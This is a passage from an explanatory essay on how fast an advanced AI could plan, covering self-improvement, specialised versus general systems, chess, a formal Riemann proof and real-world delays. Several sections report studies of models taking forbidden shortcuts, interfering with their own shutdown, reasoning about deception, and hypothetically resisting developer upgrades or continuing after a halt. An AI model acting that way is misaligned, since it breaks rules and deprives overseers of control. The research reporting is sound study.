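To include this risk in the upgrade example, suppose the upgraded agent keeps its original goal with probability *g* and otherwise abandons the project. If there is plenty of time, the upgrade is worthwhile only if *g* is above 57%. If there is a 20% chance that the upgrade would make the project late, *g* has to be above 71%.

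Whether a real system would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and ensuring that its successor shares its goals. Salib considers all six possible orders. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and ensuring shared goals the hardest, so an AI would probably understand the risk well before it could remove it. He therefore predicts that progress will pause for a while at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

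There are several replies to Salib:

- Some improvements, such as the faster chips behind OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, leave the goals alone. Salib accepts that faster hardware is a relatively safe kind of improvement, but he expects it to require conspicuous work, perhaps even a new chip factory, and thinks that running at a very different speed could still change an AI's priorities. However, an AI with money or a cooperative owner could simply rent faster chips.
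- Exact copies start with the same goals. Salib answers that if each copy's goal refers to itself, such as "maximise the metal that I bend", the copies become rivals. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members intended.
- An AI could check an upgrade before adopting it. Sotala suggests that it could try to prove that a change preserves its goals, or test modified copies over a long period. Testing would reduce the risk, but a proof would require a much better understanding of large neural networks than researchers now have.
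- A rational agent may not need to protect its goals at all. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. If they are right, an AI might accept an upgrade that changed its goals, and Salib's argument would lose much of its force. Gallow's finding that random desires favour their own preservation points the other way.

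Recognising a danger also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop. Salib suggests that competition may explain why people keep improving AI despite the risks. He thinks AIs could cooperate more easily than people to avoid such a race, but this is a prediction about systems nobody has observed.

### Whether trained models have goals of this kind

Omohundro and Bostrom start with an agent that has a goal and chooses means to achieve it. A language model may not fit that description. Training rewards certain outputs, but Thorstad points out that this doesn't show what a trained system pursues internally, and not everyone agrees that it will learn to optimise any function of its own. Gallow asks why intelligent technology should need desires, when most technology performs tasks and has desires only in a loose sense.

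A system might not need a lasting goal to behave as Bostrom describes. A planning agent has to choose means to an end, at least while it works on a task. If it needs more computing power to finish a plan on time, it might try to get some, even if it would not seek any after the task. Tests of behaviour can detect such attempts without settling whether the system really wants anything.

### How models behaved in tests

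Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten models on seven realistic office and computing tasks. In each task, the model could follow the official procedure or take a shortcut, such as using another team's budget without approval. The researchers varied the rules and circumstances in eight ways and ran each combination three times, for 1,680 runs in all. Software checked what the model had done, so the result didn't depend on how the model explained its behaviour.

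Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The table gives the number for each set of circumstances, calculated from the published total and differences.

| Circumstances | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Forbidden, with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes and existential language | 3 | 1.4% |
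| Rules vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The overall rate of 5.1% includes runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut. When the rules clearly forbade it and the official procedure worked, models took it in 17 of 840 runs, or about 2%. Blocking the official procedure had by far the largest effect, but models still avoided the shortcut more than 80% of the time.

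When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it 17 times if it helped with the task and once if it didn't. This is good evidence that usefulness also influenced their choices. The result fits a weak form of the instrumental argument, in which the goal comes from the current task.

Two versions of Google's Gemini accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had none. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent strategic planning against users' wishes. In most of the cases they reviewed, the model had tried the official procedure first. In a small follow-up, reminding the Gemini models of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

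None of the seven tasks gave a model the chance to improve itself. The closest ones tested whether it would take extra money or computing time. The tasks were also short and affected no real people, so the rates can't be applied directly to an agent that runs a project for months.

A second experiment looked at the effect of training. The instrumental argument might suggest that reinforcement learning, which directly rewards success, would increase this behaviour. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, 76 prompts about behaviour such as deception, resisting shutdown and running extra copies. Another AI judged whether the answers expressed instrumental reasoning.

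The share of such answers was 25% after the model had learned to imitate good examples and 38% after further training on which answers people preferred. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% in the final version. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 36% at the first stage to 22% at the last. Training for success did not steadily increase instrumental reasoning in this case.

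However, the exact percentages are uncertain. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The experiment also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so if later versions reasoned at greater length, some of their answers may have been cut off before there was much to judge. Writing about avoiding shutdown is also very different from trying to avoid it.

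### Did the prompts cause the behaviour?

Some earlier experiments produced much higher rates. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which models working on simple maths problems often interfered with their own shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined the set-up and concluded that unclear instructions could explain much of this behaviour. When a model is told both to finish its task and to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority. Continuing to work would then be a misreading of what the user wanted, not necessarily an attempt to survive.

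Other tests place models in dramatic fictional situations, such as a threat to replace them, and a model may respond by playing the role the story seems to call for. A March 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues used more realistic scenarios and found low rates of the behavior being tested, though the rates changed greatly with wording that encouraged the model to act independently.

*Instrumental Choices* gave clear instructions and left the shortcut out of the prompt to try to avoid these problems. The low rates in its baseline support the view that earlier prompts caused some of the behaviour. But the behaviour didn't disappear, and the difference between useful and useless shortcuts is hard to attribute to wording alone. Models may also have suspected, without saying so, that they were being tested. Reviewers found clear signs of this suspicion in 11 of the 1,680 runs, but they could see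 only what the models had written.

The cause may matter less to users than to the theory. A planning agent that takes another hospital's supplies because it misunderstood its instructions does as much damage as one that decided to take them through its own reasoning. However, clearer instructions would be a good remedy for the misunderstanding, but they might do little to stop a system that understood the rules and broke them anyway.

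### Developers have their own reasons

AI companies improve their systems to earn money and stay ahead of competitors. They already use their models to help build new ones, so self-improvement can happen even if the models have no drive to improve themselves. One participant in the forum discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* expects developers to have AIs improve themselves as soon as the AIs are smart enough, whatever the AIs would prefer.

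Developers' control over AI systems weakens Salib's conclusion more than any flaw in his reasoning about AI does. He may be right that a capable system would have reasons not to build a successor, but progress would pause only if the system could refuse, persuade its developers to stop, or do the work badly. A company could train it to cooperate or use a different model.

If every developer decided to stop, a loop that depended only on them would stop too. But if a system had its own reason to continue, and the means to do so, the developers' decision might not be enough to stop it. The table applies this distinction between the two motives to some of the main risks.

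| Risk | Does it require a drive in the system? |
|---|---|
| New versions arrive faster than people can test them | No, competition between companies is enough |
| An AI passes on a flaw when it helps to train its successor | No, it can do so by accident |
| People use more capable AI for crime or weapons | No, the motive is theirs |
| A system deceives people or breaks rules to finish a task | No, though it may need a goal tied to the task |
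| A system takes extra money or computing power to upgrade itself | Yes, unless someone has told it to |
| A system keeps improving itself after its developers call a halt | Yes, unless it has misunderstood them or someone else is directing it |

Salib also stresses that AI could cause great harm without improving itself, because systems could hack or deceive, and people could deliberately misuse them. Evidence that AI would not seek to improve itself would therefore reduce concern about only some of the risks.

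A system with strong goals of its own might try to avoid an upgrade its developer had planned, because the new training might change those goals. Bostrom, Gallow and Salib all find some reason for an agent to keep its current goals.

The hospitals would benefit from a better planner whether the reason for the upgrade came from the system or its developer, but they should care who decides when it happens. A developer can test a new version on old plans and release it between emergencies. If the planner itself decided to spend four weeks on an upgrade while the port was closed, that would be a serious problem, even if its final plan were excellent.

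## When a specialised system beats a general one

Chess engines are an obvious counterexample to generality, the last of the six premises. They have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s but cannot do anything else. If most planning consists of well-defined tasks, a collection of specialised systems might out-plan an AGI at a fraction of the cost.

### The case for specialisation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue for specialisation on the grounds that computing power is finite, so a system that uses more of it on one task has less for others. Training on several tasks helps when the tasks have something in common. But tasks can also push the same weights in opposite directions, so that learning one makes the system worse at another, which researchers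 call negative transfer. Many large "general" models already send each piece of text to a few specialised groups of parameters, and Goldfeder and colleagues take this as a sign that breadth depends on specialisation inside the model.

A specialised program can also use the structure of its problem. Suppose a truck has to visit 20 hospitals and return to its depot. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would take 77 years. A method from 1962 stores the best route through each subset of hospitals and builds longer routes out of shorter ones. It always finds the shortest route, in about 20² × 2²⁰, or 420 million, steps, which take under half a second at a billion steps a second. A language model that reasons about the route in words is not guaranteed to find it.

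Goldfeder and colleagues point out that even simple kinds of planning problem become too hard for any computer in the worst case. A specialised planner can avoid the worst cases by limiting the situations, goals and actions it handles. This is a good reason to exploit the structure of each problem, but a general system can do that too if it recognises the truck problem and writes a program to solve it.

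They also accept the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of the subject. They think engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but that the system will still do better if it trains only on proteins.

### What the "no free lunch" theorems prove

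Part of the argument for specialised systems rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems prove that if every possible problem is equally likely, all search methods do equally well on average.

For example, suppose each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. If all eight are equally likely, it doesn't matter which box you open first, because each contains a prize in four of them. If you find prizes in two boxes, two equally likely arrangements remain, one with a prize in the third box and one without, so you have learned nothing about that box. No strategy for choosing which box to open next does better, on average, than choosing at random.

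Now suppose the three boxes always have the same contents. Only two arrangements are possible, and opening one box reveals what is in the others. A method built on the assumption that boxes resemble each other will beat one without it.

Real problems are much more like the second case. No compression program can shorten even one in a thousand of all possible 1,000-bit strings by more than ten bits, because there are too few shorter strings to represent them, but ordinary software shrinks English text by more than half. The theorems therefore average over problems that are almost all noise, which planners hardly ever face. For example, hospitals that used a lot of saline last month will probably use a lot this month.

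The no-free-lunch theorems apply to specialised systems too. Averaged over all possible problems, a chess engine does no better than any other method. The theorems show that a method needs assumptions that fit its problems, and some assumptions fit many problems. The measure of intelligence that Genewein and colleagues use as a guide averages performance over all tasks a computer could in principle handle, but it gives simpler tasks more weight, so one general method can do better than others.

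Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about finite resources doesn't depend on the theorems. A system that divided its energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. That rules out a system that is good at everything, but a hospital planner may need only a few dozen skills, many of which overlap. For example, someone who can read a shipping contract can usually read a customs form.

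### How the balance shifts as the tasks widen

Genewein and colleagues formalise the trade-off by comparing ordinary learning algorithms with AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score on their measure. A more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a fixed set of tests, but AIXI is certain to overtake it eventually as the set grows broader, provided AIXI has seen the same training data.

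The result does not quantify "eventually", and no real computer can run AIXI. The paper's example of a more specialised algorithm is a large transformer, like the language models that most people call general. Generality is a matter of degree, since such a model is broader than a chess engine but narrower than AIXI.

As an invented example, suppose a specialised system scores 95 on tasks in its field and 20 on all others, while a general system scores 80 on everything. The specialist has the higher average only when more than 80% of the work is in its field. On a job that is half inside the field, the specialist averages 57.5. Most jobs that people call planning include a good deal of work outside any one field.

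Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that even people aren't general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who is bad at chess compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) had already concluded that people aren't general, using a similarly strict standard under which an agent is not an AGI if another agent could learn something it can't. The claim about planning doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only a system with abilities about as broad as a person's.

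### Chess engines against language models

Chess allows the most direct comparison because players have numerical ratings. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game on average, with a draw counting as half a point. The ratings in the table come from several scales, so only large gaps between them are meaningful.

| System | Type | Approximate rating |
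|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17.1 | Chess engine | 3,650 |
| Queen | Small language model joined to an engine's network | 2,700 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General model | 2,130 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General model | 1,760 |

Gemini 4 Carbon was the best general model in November 2026, though its rating rests on only 13 games. Stockfish's rating comes from games against other engines, so it is hard to compare with ratings from human tournaments. But even if the table overstates the gap by 500 points, Gemini would still be about 1,000 points behind. Its expected score against Stockfish would then be 0.3%, equivalent to one draw and no wins in about 160 games.

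The engine is also cheaper and more reliable. Running GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting costs at least $1.58 a game, while Stockfish runs on a phone for practically nothing. Stockfish never tries an illegal move because it has the rules built in. Astra's first attempt at a move is legal 99.5% of the time, which gives it an 18% chance of trying at least one illegal move over 40 moves.

GPT-6 Astra is surprisingly weak at chess for such a capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's scores as 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. General ability evidently doesn't improve every skill equally. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model from 2023, plays chess about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol.

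Older comparisons can mislead. Epoch AI (2025) found in December that every frontier model chose the best move in fewer than 40% of its chess puzzles. *LLM Chess* (2025) ranked more than 50 models partly by their results against an opponent that moved at random. In July, *ChessArena* (Liu, 2026) reported that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon was rated about 600 points above Maia-1100. Language models are still far weaker than chess engines, but it is no longer true that they can't beat amateurs.

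Ratings also depend heavily on who runs the test. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,869 in April 2026, while two other leaderboards put the same model at 1,149 and about 2,180. Leaderboards use different opponents, instructions and penalties for illegal moves, so a single rating is poor evidence of how well a model plans.

The history of chess programs also shows that a narrow system can use general methods. *LLMs and path autonomy* recounts that DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed the engine Stockfish 8 after four hours of self-play. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, matched it without being given the rules. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network as well. These examples fit the argument of Goldfeder and colleagues, since the winning programs relied less on human chess knowledge but still trained for a narrow purpose.

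### AlphaFold and its successor

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, which largely determine what the proteins do. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 contest, its median error for the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their main example of what concentrating on a single goal can achieve.

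AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, is a less clear-cut example because it is specialised compared with a language model but more general than the programs it beat. It also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and it did better than many tools built for just one of these combinations. Widening the task helped because the same physics applies to all of them.

A general language model would be badly suited to predicting protein structures directly, as AlphaFold does. A protein of 300 amino acids has roughly 2,400 atoms besides hydrogen, so the model would have to write out more than 7,000 coordinates, one token after another. DeepMind has published AlphaFold's code and a database of more than 200 million predicted structures, so an agent that can search the web and run programs can use AlphaFold's predictions instead and concentrate on deciding which protein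 to study.

### Small trained models against large ones

Developers can also specialise a small language model by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on examples from one field. ChessArena includes a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters that performed nearly as well as much larger reasoning models.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, went much further with Queen, which has 4 billion parameters. It plays at the level of a typical grandmaster and beats every frontier model they tested, although it has about a thousandth as many parameters. They built it in three stages:

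1. They connected a language model to a chess network that reads the board, so that the language model could draw on the network's internal description of a position.
2. They trained the combined system to answer questions about chess positions, from easier concepts to harder ones.
3. They had it analyse the positions that would follow its best candidate moves, combine these analyses into an explanation of the current position, and learn from the result.

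They repeated the third stage seven times, and Queen's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697.

Most of Queen's strength comes from the chess network. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the network is rated 2,987 by itself, while the language model without it is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen is rated 290 points below its own chess network, so by the Elo formula it would score only about 16% against the network. The language model adds an explanation that people can follow, which might make up for the lower rating for a planner, whose colleagues need to know why a route changed.

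Queen needs about 8 billion operations per token, at two operations per parameter. A model with a thousand times as many parameters would need a thousand times as much computing if it used them all. But many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so the difference may be much smaller.

A general model can quickly overtake a specialised one, as happened in medicine in 2023. That year, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on a standard set of US medical exam questions. Later that year, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 without any medical fine-tuning. They gave it well-chosen worked examples and combined several answers to each question, which used more computing. Exam questions are also much more clearly defined than real patients' cases, so neither score shows which model would be safer in a clinic.

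A specialised system may still be worth having if it is cheap enough and the task comes up often. Suppose a hospital spends $20,000 fine-tuning a small model to sort referral letters, at 0.1 cents a letter instead of 10 cents with a general model. The hospital recovers the $20,000 after about 202,000 letters, or less than seven months at a thousand a day. But if the price of the general model falls to 1 cent a letter, breaking even takes 2.2 million letters, or about six years. Prices for a fixed level of performance have recently fallen about tenfold in a year.

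### A general model and the Riemann hypothesis

Specialised systems did well in mathematics until recently. Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean, records that the specialised system AxiomProver solved 8 of 12 problems in the Putnam, a contest for university students. In April 2026, Doroshenko listed Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, as the leader on a test of research-level proofs in Lean, with 17% solved.

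General models then advanced fast. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, but had improved a related result. In September, Claude translated the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026). On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. Alpöge chose the general approach and found a promising place to apply it, and Claude supplied much of the technical argument.

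The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to check by hand. Lean is highly specialised. Its core, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, and it has no ideas about which step to try. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checking took about a day and covered four points:

- The statement of the hypothesis was the one that experts had already vetted for Lean's shared mathematics library.
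- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

A general model also helped with the checking. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run his own tests on all 175,187 files. A second, independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the main theorems depend on. Claude ran the tests, but the kernels checked the proof, so a mistake in Claude's reasoning could not have made a false proof pass.

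The result is strong evidence against the idea that hard problems require specialised systems, since Aristotle and other provers could use Lean too but didn't find a proof. It is weaker evidence that the general model succeeded because of its breadth, since AI companies train their general models heavily on mathematics and an expert guided this one.

Success in mathematics also does not guarantee success elsewhere. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". These views are compatible because a wedding plan cannot be tested the way a proof can.

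### General systems that call, build and train specialists

The proof also shows that a general system often doesn't have to compete with a specialised one, because it can use one instead. It can call a specialist, as Claude called Lean, or build one, for example by writing a short program for the truck problem. It can also train one. Genewein and colleagues expect that an advanced AI could run through many lifetimes of simulated experience to prepare an instance for a single job.

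A general system that can call the right specialised systems can match them on their own tasks, except that each call takes time and money. A specialised system on its own still does better if those calls are too slow or expensive, or if the general system fails to recognise what kind of problem it has. The general system can also misuse its tools, for example by trusting a route from software whose map still shows a bridge that closed yesterday.

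Human planners use specialised software too, so the AGI's advantage lies in the work done before and after the software runs. Suppose the software finds a route in one second, and a person needs 30 minutes to prepare the data and interpret the result. An AGI that did that work in three minutes would finish the whole task almost ten times as fast.

### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposes that specialised systems could do everything people expect from a superintelligence. He objects that researchers usually picture a single mind pursuing its own goals, although real AI systems are products of research and development that perform tasks. He calls his alternative comprehensive AI services. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.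 A service can be very sophisticated; superhuman translation would qualify, although it requires detailed knowledge of the world.

Research and development consists of tasks, so specialised AI services could take it over and create better services. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019) summarises the prediction that this could lead to an intelligence explosion before anyone builds a single general agent.

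For the closed port, one service might count stocks, another plan routes and a third compare contracts. If the planners found they also needed to know how long insulin keeps without refrigeration, a development service would build a tool to work it out.

The usual reply is that something has to coordinate the services. For example, it has to notice that the cheapest supplier is cheap only because it uses a road that the routing service has ruled out, which requires some knowledge of every field involved. Drexler largely accepts that the whole system must be general. A slide in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019) reads "Automated service development is general intelligence". It is still disputed whether that generality requires a single agent with lasting goals.

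Whether specialised systems beat general ones may not matter much for the speed of planning. It matters more for control, because a service that stops when its task is done has little reason to acquire money or upgrade itself. Still, someone with an open-ended aim, such as making as much money as possible, might prefer one agent that needs hardly any supervision. Companies today sell something between the two, a single general model that works in many fields but usually on one bounded job at a time.

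Goldfeder and colleagues also want to combine specialists, in systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed". That should work well where engineers know in advance what each part will need from the others, as in a warehouse. Engineering the coordination is harder after a port closes, because much of the job is finding out who needs to know what.

Their goal for AI research is broader than their title suggests. They call it superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. Many researchers would call such a system an AGI, or something beyond one, so part of the disagreement is about the word "general".

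### A test for a particular task

Four questions help to predict which kind of system will do better:

- **How fixed are the rules?** Fixed rules allow programmers to build them in and search exactly. If the rules change often, a specialised system needs frequent repairs.
- **How clear is the feedback?** Fast, unambiguous results let a specialised system learn from millions of attempts. General models benefit from clear feedback too, as their progress in mathematics shows.
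- **How many fields does the task cross?** Each extra field adds facts that a specialised system can't take into account.
- **How costly is an error?** Costly errors favour whichever system can guarantee its answer or make it easy to check. The guarantee covers only the problem as someone has stated it, though, and a perfect solution to the wrong problem can be the most expensive error of all.

| Task | Rules | Feedback | Fields | Cost of an error | Likely best choice |
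|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Completely fixed | Clear, after each game | One | A lost game | A chess engine |
| Protein structure | Fixed by physics | Clear, but laboratory work is slow | Few | Wasted experiments | A specialised predictor |
| Warehouse routing | Fixed until the layout changes | Clear within minutes | One or two | A short delay | Routing software, with help for unusual cases |
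| Hospital-supply plan | Change with strikes, laws and people | Late and incomplete | Many | Patients without medicine | A general planner with specialised tools and human checks |

Whether a specialised or a general system is better can change within a single task, such as warehouse routing. On a normal day, routing software can send each worker or robot along the shortest path, and a general model would only add cost. If a pallet of chemicals leaks, someone has to decide which aisles to close, whom to tell and which orders can wait. The routing software becomes useful again once its map shows the closed aisles.

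In the hospital plan, exact routes can matter less than the choice of supplier. If transport costs $1 million and the general planner's routes are 3% longer than necessary, the hospitals waste about $30,000. Choosing a supplier that can't deliver could cost far more, and no routing program would detect that mistake.

Specialised tools might help the human team more than they help the AGI. Suppose that 45 of the team's 180 hours of desk work are calculations that better software could do almost instantly. The team would then need 135 hours of desk work and 60 hours of waiting, or 195 hours instead of 240. With the same software, an AGI that did desk work ten times as fast would need 73.5 hours instead of 78. The software saves the team 45 hours and the AGI only 4.5, so the AGI's speed advantage falls from about 3.1 times to 2.7.

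## How to compare the machine's pace with the pace of human planning

The comparisons so far measure how long one planner takes on one plan. In a contest, two planners respond to the same events and to each other. Each has to observe what has happened, decide what to do, act, and learn whether it worked. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described air combat as a similar loop and argued that a pilot who completes it faster leaves the opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. An AGI would gain that advantage only if it completed the whole loop faster, and thinking takes up only part of each stage.

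### What faster thinking can shorten

| Stage | Faster thinking shortens | Faster thinking doesn't shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Reading reports, spotting patterns | Waiting for a stock count or a supplier's answer |
| Deciding | Comparing options, drafting the plan | Votes, signatures and legal notice periods |
| Acting | Sending orders, changing software | Driving, building and manufacturing |
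| Learning | Analysing results | The time an infection, a crop or an experiment takes |

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is an extreme case. The company settled the design in January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on December 18 that year. A machine that designed it instantly would have saved about two days out of eleven months, because volunteers would still have had to receive their doses and researchers would still have had to wait to see who fell ill.

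Without good planning, though, those eleven months would have been longer. The previous record for a new vaccine, set in the 1960s, was about four years. Companies saved time by overlapping the phases of their trials and starting to manufacture before they had results. A planner can't make an infection develop faster, but it can often find slow steps that could run at the same time.

Legal procedures can also cause delays. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

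MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine history running ten times as fast while people stay the same. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". People facing a faster opponent can make worse plans as well as finish them too late.

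### How far ahead any planner can see

A fast planner can avoid some slow stages by predicting their results. This works for a truck's arrival time, but much less well for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome.

Weather is the best-studied example. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated that day-to-day forecasts are useful for about 10 days, and that measuring the starting conditions ten times as accurately would add at most five days. A tenfold improvement halves the initial error about 3.3 times, so a gain of five days implies that errors double roughly every day and a half. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement would add 10 days and a thousandfold improvement 15. The real gains would be smaller, because errors at the scale of a single cloud can double within hours.

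More computing power can't replace missing measurements. GraphCast, a 2023 Google DeepMind model, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute, while conventional models need a supercomputer. It delivers the forecast much sooner but doesn't predict the weather weeks further ahead.

The exact limit is still in dispute. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts fitted the weather that followed, and the forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. But they needed the later weather to make the adjustments, so a forecaster couldn't do the same in advance. The result suggests that better starting data, if forecasters could collect it, might extend forecasts further than Zhang and colleagues expected.

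Human affairs are hard to predict in a different way, because people react to predictions. If a hospital planner foresees a saline shortage and buys the remaining stock, other hospitals will notice and change their plans. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. This prediction is less certain than the limit on weather forecasting, because it depends on a judgement about how much human forecasters already get right.

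Speed is still useful when events can't be predicted. No planner can know today whether a storm will close the harbour in three weeks, but a fast one can prepare for both cases and wait until the forecast is reliable. A slow planner may have to commit to one plan before then.

### The port plan with faster outsiders

If the outsiders in the port example still take 60 working hours to answer, the machine finishes in about eight working days, compared with thirty for the human team.

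If the outsiders also automated their work, answered ten times as fast and never closed, the 60 hours of waiting would become six. With 9.9 hours of desk work, the plan would take 15.9 hours, so a machine that started at 5 p.m. on a Monday would finish just before 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The human team needs six calendar weeks, or 1,008 hours, so the machine would be about 63 times as fast.

| Planner | Outsiders | Calendar time | Speed-up |
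|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty people | Human | 1,008 hours | 1 |
| Twenty people | Automated | about 780 hours | 1.3 |
| Machine | Human | about 236 hours | 4.3 |
| Machine | Automated | 15.9 hours | 63 |

Automating the outsiders makes the human team only 1.3 times as fast, and replacing the team alone makes the job 4.3 times as fast. Doing both makes the job far more than 5.5 times as fast (roughly the product of the two gains), because each change removes the delay that limited the other. The machine's advantage therefore depends on how much of the world around it also runs at machine speed.

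One slow office can remove most of the gain. Suppose customs officials account for 24 of the 60 hours and keep working at human speed, so their answers take three office days. Even if everything else happens overnight, the plan isn't ready until 5 p.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after the start. The planning is then 14 times as fast as the human team's, down from 63 times.

The supplies also have to reach the hospitals. If the first shipment takes five days, medicine arrives after 47 days with the human planners and after less than six with the fully automated system. This reduces the automated system's speed advantage to about eight times, but patients still get medicine more than 41 days sooner.

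### Faster discovery and slower repair in software

Software security is a useful real example because AI finds flaws quickly, while people still decide how to fix them and when to install the fixes. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and security researchers access to its models for this work. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, and records its findings in a public ledger.

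By November 2, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers, according to a review by the security firm VulnCheck described in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That would mean maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. The review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), adds that Anthropic's total findings rose by 11,813 in about eight weeks, while fixes rose by 15.

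Human review was also the bottleneck before the reports went out. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand.

The ledger probably exaggerates how slowly people respond. Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches, and VulnCheck found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to the company, twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Some reports give maintainers nothing to fix. The lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, examined 34 reports and rejected 19.

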